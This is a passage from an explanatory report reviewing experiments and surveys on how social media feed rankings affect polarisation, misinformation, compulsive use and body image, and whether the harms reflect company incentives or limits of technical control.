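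Causes can also interact in the opposite way, with each repair achieving little without the other. Suppose that repairing incentives alone would reduce the harm from 100 to 95, repairing control alone would reduce it to 90, and repairing both would again reduce it to 10. This could happen if a company needs both a reason to reduce harm and measurements that show it what to change. The Shapley value is then 42.5 for incentives and 47.5 for control. But a study of a lawsuit that changed only incentives would find a reduction of 5, and a study of a better classifier that improved only control would find a reduction of 10. Someone who read both studies might well conclude that the users caused the harm.

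## Experiments that change what the feed shows

Researchers can measure a ranking's effects by giving randomly chosen users a different feed and comparing them with users who keep the ordinary one. Some researchers have worked with Meta, which changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Others have worked without the platforms' cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, the extension captures the posts that the platform sends, applies the researchers' changes and displays the result. Most of these experiments use reranking, which changes the order of posts after the platform's own system has scored them.

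An extension can rerank only the posts it receives, while the company can choose from every candidate post. If outsiders reduce a harm by reranking, the company could probably do the same.

Most of the experiments concern politics, and they usually measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. Surveys measure it partly by asking people how warmly they feel about each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers often report results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny, and one of 0.5 is substantial.

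### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether Twitter's ranking gave people the tweets they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten chosen by the engagement ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

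The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). Participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so the ranking increased the proxy for what people wanted while showing them political tweets they wanted less.

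Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A company that ranked by stated preference would be using a better proxy, but it would still have to decide whether to show people the attacks they say they want to see. One variant avoided this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Both stated-preference feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

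The version of the paper that Milli and colleagues published in 2025 describes a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer surveys about posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are scarce. If surveys help keep users, companies have a financial reason to rely on them more, so a technical obstacle could explain the minor role of stated preferences at least as well as a commercial one.

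Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that the mismatch comes from X's ranking rather than from the accounts people follow. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts had a slightly negative correlation with users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

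Epstein and colleagues suspect that when people reply to argue with posts that conflict with their values, the ranking learns to show them more such posts. People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with, and among Democrats the posts that drew replies ran slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. In the weights that X released in August 2026, the ratio was 10. No experiment has tested this feedback loop, and the evidence on reactions comes from just 149 people. If Epstein and colleagues are right, company incentives and the limits of technical control both contribute, because X chose to weight replies heavily and its prediction doesn't separate angry replies from friendly ones.

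### Turning the ranking off

Critics often propose going back to chronological feeds. Meta let academics test this during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, while a control group kept the ranked one. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

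According to Iyer's (2023) summary of the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of their feed that came from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Their polarisation, political knowledge and political participation did not differ significantly from the control group's.

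The same change therefore increased misinformation but reduced hostility. Untrustworthy sources supplied only about 3% of what people saw on Facebook with the ordinary ranking and about 5% without it, so the increase in misinformation was small in absolute terms. Misinformation probably increased because a chronological feed removes the platform's demotions along with its optimisation. The pattern was similar on X. When 243 users alternated between its two feeds in late 2023, the ranked feed contained less news, but the news was slightly more reliable.

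Removing optimisation therefore does not cure misinformation. Meta has a motive to avoid chronological feeds, since people spend less time on them, but this motive can explain only the harms that a chronological feed would reduce, such as incivility.

Other experiments in the same project changed one part of the ranking. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. Their knowledge of the news was 0.07 standard deviations lower, and they were no less polarised. Facebook could therefore have reduced exposure to misinformation by removing reshared posts, but this would also have reduced engagement and users'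 knowledge of the news.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, also from 2023, reports an experiment that cut the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including belief in false claims. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated and likewise had no effect on attitudes.

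### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ordinary ranking changed during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes applied to the control group, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation.

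Guess and colleagues replied to the criticism. Their original paper had already warned that a comparison with another ranking system might give different results. That warning is fair, but readers can't easily apply it if they don't know that the ranking changed partway through the experiment.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that difference might have remained without the emergency measures. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% lower. If the measures began on election day, they covered only about 50 of the experiment's 91 days, and the difference without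 them would have been about 32%. To account for the whole difference, they would have had to remove about three-quarters of the untrustworthy content from the ranked feed during those 50 days.

These figures are imprecise because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. They still suggest that Facebook's everyday ranking also showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than Guess and colleagues reported.

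The emergency measures are also evidence for the incentive explanation of the harm. The election gave Facebook a stronger reason to limit misinformation but no new technology, and exposure to untrustworthy news fell straight away. This is close to the test in which incentives change and technology doesn't. Facebook later withdrew the measures, and some employees said it did so for the sake of growth. The evidence is limited because the news itself changed after the election, and because Facebook has never disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Outsiders can't tell which ones worked, or how many accurate posts they suppressed.

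Meta also helped choose the questions and methods of the 2020 studies. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the research rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had made the academics less independent.

### Turning the ranking on

The volunteers in the 2020 experiments were already used to ranked feeds when the researchers switched the ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one.

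Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed did not significantly change engagement or opinions. Affective polarisation didn't change in either group.

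The difference may come from whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues used an extension to record the first 100 posts in people's ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

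If this explanation is right, a chronological feed keeps some of the ranking's earlier influence, so switching the ranking off for three months, as Meta did, may reveal little about what the ranking did while it was on. The evidence is weaker than the total sample suggests, because only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed. They had also chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

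The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted a conservative tilt. Conservative posts may simply have drawn more reactions. The platform's ranking had favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Either way, the ranking raised engagement, which gave X a commercial reason to keep it.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranking except for hostile posts, which they moved. Their browser extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four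 of these attitudes, and such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, with the first three as a baseline. For some of the 1,256 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw 91% fewer of them. They ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. For others, the extension added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and they ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each change equals about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, although the margin of error is wide and the warming could be as small as 0.2 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

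A small team with no access to X's systems found a way to reduce hostility. X can also run a language model over its posts, and it can choose replacements from a far larger pool, so something other than a lack of means is keeping it from doing this.

In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and inferred that any real effect would be small. Their repost figures don't quite support that inference. With fewer hostile posts, people reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. With more hostile posts, they reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. Differences that large would matter to a company if they were real, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

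### The engagement cost of hiding toxic content

A longer experiment did find a downside to hiding toxic content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid such content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, reports that there were 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile.

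People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. What they wrote was also less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, which may be why they engage with material they find unpleasant.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that platforms, which earn money from each advertisement, have a motive to leave toxic content in the feed. But it doesn't establish that any company acted on that motive. A ranking trained on engagement would promote toxic posts even if nobody at the company had noticed that such posts hold people's attention.

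The experiment may also overstate what a company would lose. A platform that demoted toxic posts could fill the space with its best remaining candidates, most of which an extension can't reach. Delays may also be a problem, since an extension needs time to process a page and users may get impatient. The team registered a follow-up experiment to check this, *Perception of browser extension* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). Their pilot suggested that delay makes no difference, but they plan to adjust the original estimates if the follow-up finds that it does.

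### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of this kind. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 people using Facebook, X or Reddit on desktop computers either kept the platforms' own rankings or got one of five alternatives. Other researchers had proposed three of the five in a competition. Google's Jigsaw unit, which develops tools for moderating online discussion, partly funded the other two.

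| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
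| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which was meant to inform people, didn't measurably improve what they knew, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to counter misinformation by adding reliable sources to the feed.

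On average, the new rankings reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds a day on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds a day on X. Facebook therefore has a small commercial reason to refuse such a change, while X apparently doesn't. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best even for its own business, so some changes might help both the company and society.

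If X wants people to spend more time on the site, its engineers missed an improvement that outsiders found, as the control explanation predicts. But X may instead be pursuing something other than time on desktop computers, such as advertising revenue, use of its phone app or its owner's preferences. Extra time also doesn't mean users were better off, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model. People might have scrolled for longer because they couldn't find what they came for.

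Users reported slightly worse experiences under the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Raising constructive posts while lowering outrage had no significant effect on users' experience, so it is the most promising of the five rankings. A company choosing between them would still have to weigh reducing hostility between parties against what its users enjoy, and more data wouldn't settle that choice.

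### What trials on individuals miss

In all of these experiments, the participants' feeds changed but almost everyone else's stayed the same. In 2020 Facebook had at least 208 million active adult users in the United States, so an experiment with 23,000 participants reached about one in 9,000. If a publisher had a million American followers, about 110 of them would have been in the experiment. Even if all 110 stopped seeing its posts, the publisher wouldn't notice and would have no reason to write differently. The participants' friends also kept sharing what the ordinary ranking showed them.

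Trials on scattered individuals can therefore miss effects that depend on sharing, such as the tenfold loss of reach in Narayanan's simulation of demotion. The loss was large because people who missed the post could not pass it on. If researchers made only a few scattered people 20% less likely to see a post, its total reach would hardly change, and they would reasonably conclude that demotion has a modest effect.

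Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform adopts them. They cite related experiments in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising posts, and they expect journalists and politicians to change what they write once constructive posts get more reach. The fall in toxic writing among Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' participants gives this expectation some support. But creators could learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, for instance by adding a compassionate opening to an otherwise hostile post. Immorlica and colleagues' model predicts something similar for clickbait. An experiment with a few thousand participants gives creators no reason to write more constructively or to imitate what the classifier rewards.

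The length of these experiments also limits what they can show. Stray and colleagues think six months is long enough for users to adjust to a new ranking, but ten days, the length of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, probably isn't. Even six months may be too short for creators to change their habits or for users to rebuild the list of accounts they follow.

For the same reasons, the null results from 2020 don't rule out large effects on society. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades. Suppose that changing the ranking for everyone had ten times the effect of changing it for one person. An individual effect of just under 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the 2020 experiments to detect, could then correspond to more than a quarter of that rise. But there are other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise.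 Polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

To measure effects on creators and networks, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities at once, such as every user in a randomly chosen set of cities, and keep it that way long enough for local publishers to adapt. Outsiders with a browser extension can't do this, but the platforms can, so a company that doesn't know how a different ranking would affect a whole network may have chosen not to find out.

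## Experiments and surveys on compulsive use and body image

Most reranking experiments measured political attitudes. Researchers who study compulsive use and body image usually change how long people spend on an app or which pictures they see, rather than how the app ranks content. These experiments can show that social media causes a harm, but not that the recommender system is responsible, because an app also contains friends, messages, like counts and advertisements. They provide even less evidence about whether the company could have prevented the harm.

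The distinction matters because a social network may be able to harm people without ranking anything. When Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, it worsened students' mental health, according to a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin. Facebook had no news feed at the time, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*.

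### Using an app for longer than planned

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates compulsive use from enjoyable use by comparing how much people use an app with how much they would have chosen to beforehand. It defines using the app more than that as a self-control problem. Addiction combines this problem with habit formation, in which using an app today makes people want to use it more later.

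In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed software that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

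To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. When asked to choose between three more weeks of access to the limits and various sums of money, participants gave up an average of $4.20 to have the limits. Someone who expected to stick to their plans would have little reason to pay for them.

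Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Of this, 22 minutes come from the experiment, assuming that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. The other 26 minutes, more than half of the estimate, come from a model that projects how much further use would fall as habits weakened. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave larger numbers. The 31% is a share of minutes, not of people, and it leaves out TikTok.

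The amount of use due to self-control problems varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a summary of the experiment for policymakers, reports that these problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Minutes alone don't show whether use is problematic, but the surveys give some evidence. Both the payments and the limits reduced reports of losing sleep and having difficulty putting the phone down. The payments raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, depression or anxiety.

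These results offer some support for the incentive explanation. When the researchers walked people through setting limits, 89% set them. Most large platforms and phones already have similar tools, but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. A company that sells attention has a reason not to promote a tool that cuts use by 16%. However, Apple doesn't run a social media feed, and its Screen Time also lets people override a limit at once. Part of the difficulty is technical, because people abandon limits that are too strict and ignore ones that are too weak. Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend their limits after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, on the theory that temptation fades quickly, but they still regard how hard limits should be to override as an open question.

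The experiment doesn't show how much of the overuse comes from the ranking. People in Meta's 2020 trial spent less time on chronological feeds, but they might simply have enjoyed them less. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning both the type of feed and the option to set limits. If people with a ranked feed set stricter limits, or paid more for them, than people with a chronological feed, the ranking may be leading people to overuse the app. If people with a ranked feed spent longer on the app but had no more interest in limits, the ranking would probably just be making the feed better.

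### Quitting Facebook or Instagram

Allcott and Gentzkow also led the largest experiment on quitting social media, as part of Meta's collaboration with academics during the 2020 election. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds and asked those who clicked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts. Only people who would do it for $25 a week could take part. The sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week. Since everyone had agreed to quit for a while, the two groups had similar reasons to expect an effect on their mood.

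After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks. Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the risk of chance findings across the 61 outcomes they measured. The effects are roughly equivalent to 4% of people changing their answer about happiness from "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is 15% as large.

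About a quarter of the participants provided usable data on which apps they opened. People who quit Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps, while people who quit Facebook freed 37 minutes and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with a mix of alternatives, including TikTok and YouTube, which also have recommender systems. If all of these systems were equally harmful, replacing one with another would have no effect, however large the harm. The results show that Facebook, and perhaps Instagram, is slightly worse for people's mood than whatever they replace it with.

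The sample may also bias the estimate of harm, though the direction is uncertain. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those unwilling to give up Instagram for six weeks for $25 a week didn't take part. They may well include the most compulsive users, which would make the experiment understate the harm, but they would also include the people who benefit most from the app.

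### Staying because everyone else does

Some people use an app they dislike because their friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how common this is among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if their answers implied that they would accept it. Students therefore did best by answering honestly, because asking for too much could mean missing an offer they would have liked, and asking for too little could mean quitting for less than the app was worth to them.

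The researchers then asked how much money the student would need to quit if all the other participants at the university were also being offered money to quit. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participants, including the student, deactivate together. They said they would carry out this mass deactivation if two-thirds of the university signed up. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of it happening at about 45%.

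| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Others also get offers to quit | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row shows the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and both apps look valuable by it. But it doesn't account for the disadvantage of being the only person who has left. If everyone left together, the average user would rather be without the app. Students valued navigation apps positively even when everybody would lose them together, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the result.

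The share of users who feel this way is less certain. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that when money was involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone quit. But when the researchers only asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform, the figures were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, so which app people regret more depends on the method. The sample was also self-selected, since only about half of the students who began the surveys chose to take part in the deactivation study.

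Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Fewer mentioned addiction, so wishing an app didn't exist is weak evidence of compulsive use. A time limit helps somebody who can't stop scrolling, but a student who stays on Instagram to keep up with friends needs the friends to leave too. The same problem could arise with a chronological feed, since people stay because others do.

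Bursztyn and colleagues identify a commercial motive that has little to do with ranking, which is to gain customers by making life worse for people who don't use the product. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles so that everyone can see who doesn't own an iPhone. Their experiment doesn't test whether TikTok or Instagram does anything similar.

Even people who leave a platform together may only move the problem to other apps. In a later experiment, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán had groups of peers cut their use of TikTok and Instagram together. Participants spent more of their time on other social apps than people in earlier studies who had quit alone.

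### Body image

Spending less time on social media can improve how young people feel about their appearance, at least for a few weeks. Thai, Davis and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 (*Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*). All had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media on their phones for at least two hours a day. The researchers asked a random half to cut down to one hour a day for three weeks and checked daily screenshots of their screen-time reports. This group's use fell from 168 minutes a day to 78.

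On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with appearance rose from 2.95 to 3.15 in the group that cut down and from 2.72 to 2.76 in the control group. Satisfaction with weight rose from 3.16 to 3.32 in the first group and stayed at about 3.0 in the control group. The net gains were about 0.15 points each, which is modest for giving up an hour and a half a day. The trial is also fairly weak evidence, because the researchers hadn't registered it in advance, the two groups differed somewhat at the start, and the analysis covered only 220 of the 279 people recruited. It also can't identify what caused the harm, since the students saw less of everything.

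In more specific experiments, researchers typically show one group photographs of attractive or very fit people, show another group something else, and ask both how they feel about their bodies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* pools experiments from 48 articles in which people saw others who seemed better off than themselves, most often better-looking. Body image was worse by 0.31 standard deviations on average, which would put the average viewer at about the 38th percentile of the comparison group. This is several times the effect of quitting Instagram on mood, but the two aren't comparable, because the experiments with pictures usually measure an immediate reaction to concentrated exposure.

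The newest synthesis covers "fitspiration", posts that promote exercise and healthy eating with pictures of toned bodies. Valerie Gruest and Nathan Walter combined 26 studies with 6,111 participants, who typically saw 10 to 100 such images or videos. According to the publisher's announcement, *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults* (2026), the posts worsened body image and mood and strengthened motivation to diet and exercise, sometimes to an unrealistic degree. The effects were similar for men and women, though most participants were women.

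This makes body image a hard problem for a platform. A post about healthy eating breaks no sensible rule, and some viewers presumably benefit from it. Promoting posts that celebrate a variety of body types isn't an obvious solution either. In one experiment covered by the 48-article review, such posts made young women more satisfied with their bodies but also made them think about themselves more in terms of how they look. Even a company that wanted to protect its users would still have to decide what to show them, as the control explanation predicts.

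### From pictures to feeds

The researchers chose the pictures in all of these experiments. Blaming a recommender system would also require evidence that it shows people more such pictures than another ranking would, and that the extra exposure does lasting damage.

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, collected 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained over four times as many dieting videos and more than twice as many videos about appearance and exercise. TikTok's recommender evidently responds to something that distinguishes these users. But the study compared existing feeds without changing them, so it can't show whether the videos made anyone's disorder worse or whether people who were already ill had sought them out.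 Both probably happen, as the feedback loop in engagement ranking suggests.

Participants interviewed for a study described in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* felt bombarded with diet advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders. Many also used the platforms to find practical advice on recovery, though some found that recovery posts set off harmful comparisons. A filter that removed everything about eating disorders would also remove the recovery advice.

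The setting in which people see a picture may matter too. In *What is the impact of viewing social media style images*, Knight and Preston (2025) showed people body-related images in different contexts, and body satisfaction changed among those who saw them inside a social media app. In another experiment, women watched about eight minutes of TikTok videos. PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos* reports that body satisfaction fell even in the control group, whose videos had nothing to do with bodies or weight. The drop might have been caused by TikTok itself or by answering questions about one's body twice in a short time. A third group that watched no videos would help distinguish between these explanations.

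A platform can remove like counts without changing how it ranks posts. *No likes, no problem* surveyed 291 Australian women and found that two-thirds supported Instagram's decision to hide the number of likes on other people's posts. The women who opposed it were more likely to judge their own appearance by likes. If like counts harm body image, making their removal optional might therefore miss the women it would help most. The survey only collected opinions, so it doesn't show that hiding likes improves body image.

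The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on well-being, but they targeted political hostility. A ranking that targeted dieting videos could have a different effect.

### Why surveys can't settle which came first

Surveys consistently find that heavy users of social media are less happy with their bodies, but the link is weak. Thai and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.17 from an earlier meta-analysis, so differences in use account for about 3% of the differences in body image. Many of the surveys also rely on people's estimates of their own use, which match phone records poorly.

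A larger or more accurate survey still wouldn't show whether heavy Instagram use makes teenagers dislike their bodies. Suppose that 30 out of 100 heavy users dislike their bodies, compared with 20 out of 100 light users. Perhaps 20 in each group disliked their bodies to begin with, and heavy use caused another 10 to do so. Or perhaps 50 of the 200 disliked their bodies from the beginning, and 30 of them became heavy users because they wanted advice, distraction or company. The survey results would be the same in both cases, but reducing heavy use would help 10 teenagers in the first case and none in the second.

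Studies that follow the same people over time show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other. Loneliness, for instance, might lead a teenager to use Instagram more this year and feel worse about their body next year, even if Instagram didn't affect their body image. When Instagram's own researchers asked teenagers whether the app worsened their body image, they learned what the teenagers believed about the cause, which could be wrong.

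Statistical corrections don't reliably fix this. In the deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues compared standard survey methods with an experiment on the same platforms. The survey results were wrong in an unpredictable direction, so readers can't correct published correlations by adjusting them up or down.

### How a small average can hide a large harm

Even if Instagram is harmless for most users, an average improvement in mood of 0.04 standard deviations from quitting could hide serious harm to a few. The average would be the same if quitting improved the mood of one user in 25 by a full standard deviation, a very large change, and did nothing for the other 24. The app's benefits to some users can also offset its harms to others in the average. If quitting improved the mood of 10% of users by 0.8 standard deviations, worsened that of 20% by 0.2, and didn't affect the rest, the average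 would again be 0.04.

Researchers can't easily tell these cases apart with an experiment, because they can't observe the same person both quitting and not quitting during the same six weeks. In the example of one user in 25, the spread of scores among people who quit would typically be only about 2% wider than in the control group. That difference would be hard to detect even with 15,000 participants.

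Researchers therefore look for groups that respond more strongly. Quitting Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other combination of age and sex. People over 35 benefited most from quitting Facebook. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The effects weren't clearly larger for heavy users or for people who had felt worse beforehand.

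If most of the harm does fall on a small minority, company incentives and technical limits both remain possible explanations. A company might ignore the harm because the average user, who generates the revenue, is fine, or it might be unable to tell which users are in trouble.

### The dispute over adolescents

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. They point out that the decline began as these technologies spread, and that the link between heavy use and depression is particularly strong among girls. Haidt adds that a child who quits alone loses touch with friends, so experiments on individuals may miss the benefits of a whole class quitting together.

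One critic, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that researchers have looked hard for the large effects Haidt describes and have mostly found small or inconsistent ones. She thinks the results of studies that follow young people over time often fit the opposite explanation, that those who are already struggling use social media more, or use it differently. In a report released in 2023, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, similarly concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee accepted that particular features and uses could harm some young people and help others.

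The experiments don't clearly favour either side. Allcott and Gentzkow's two studies included no one under 18, and teenagers could be more vulnerable than adults or could gain more from contact with friends. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, psychological distress rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues compare this rise with the improvement from quitting Instagram, which was about 17% as large. They warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the rise, since individuals going without an app for five extra weeks is very different from a whole generation adopting it over 15 years.

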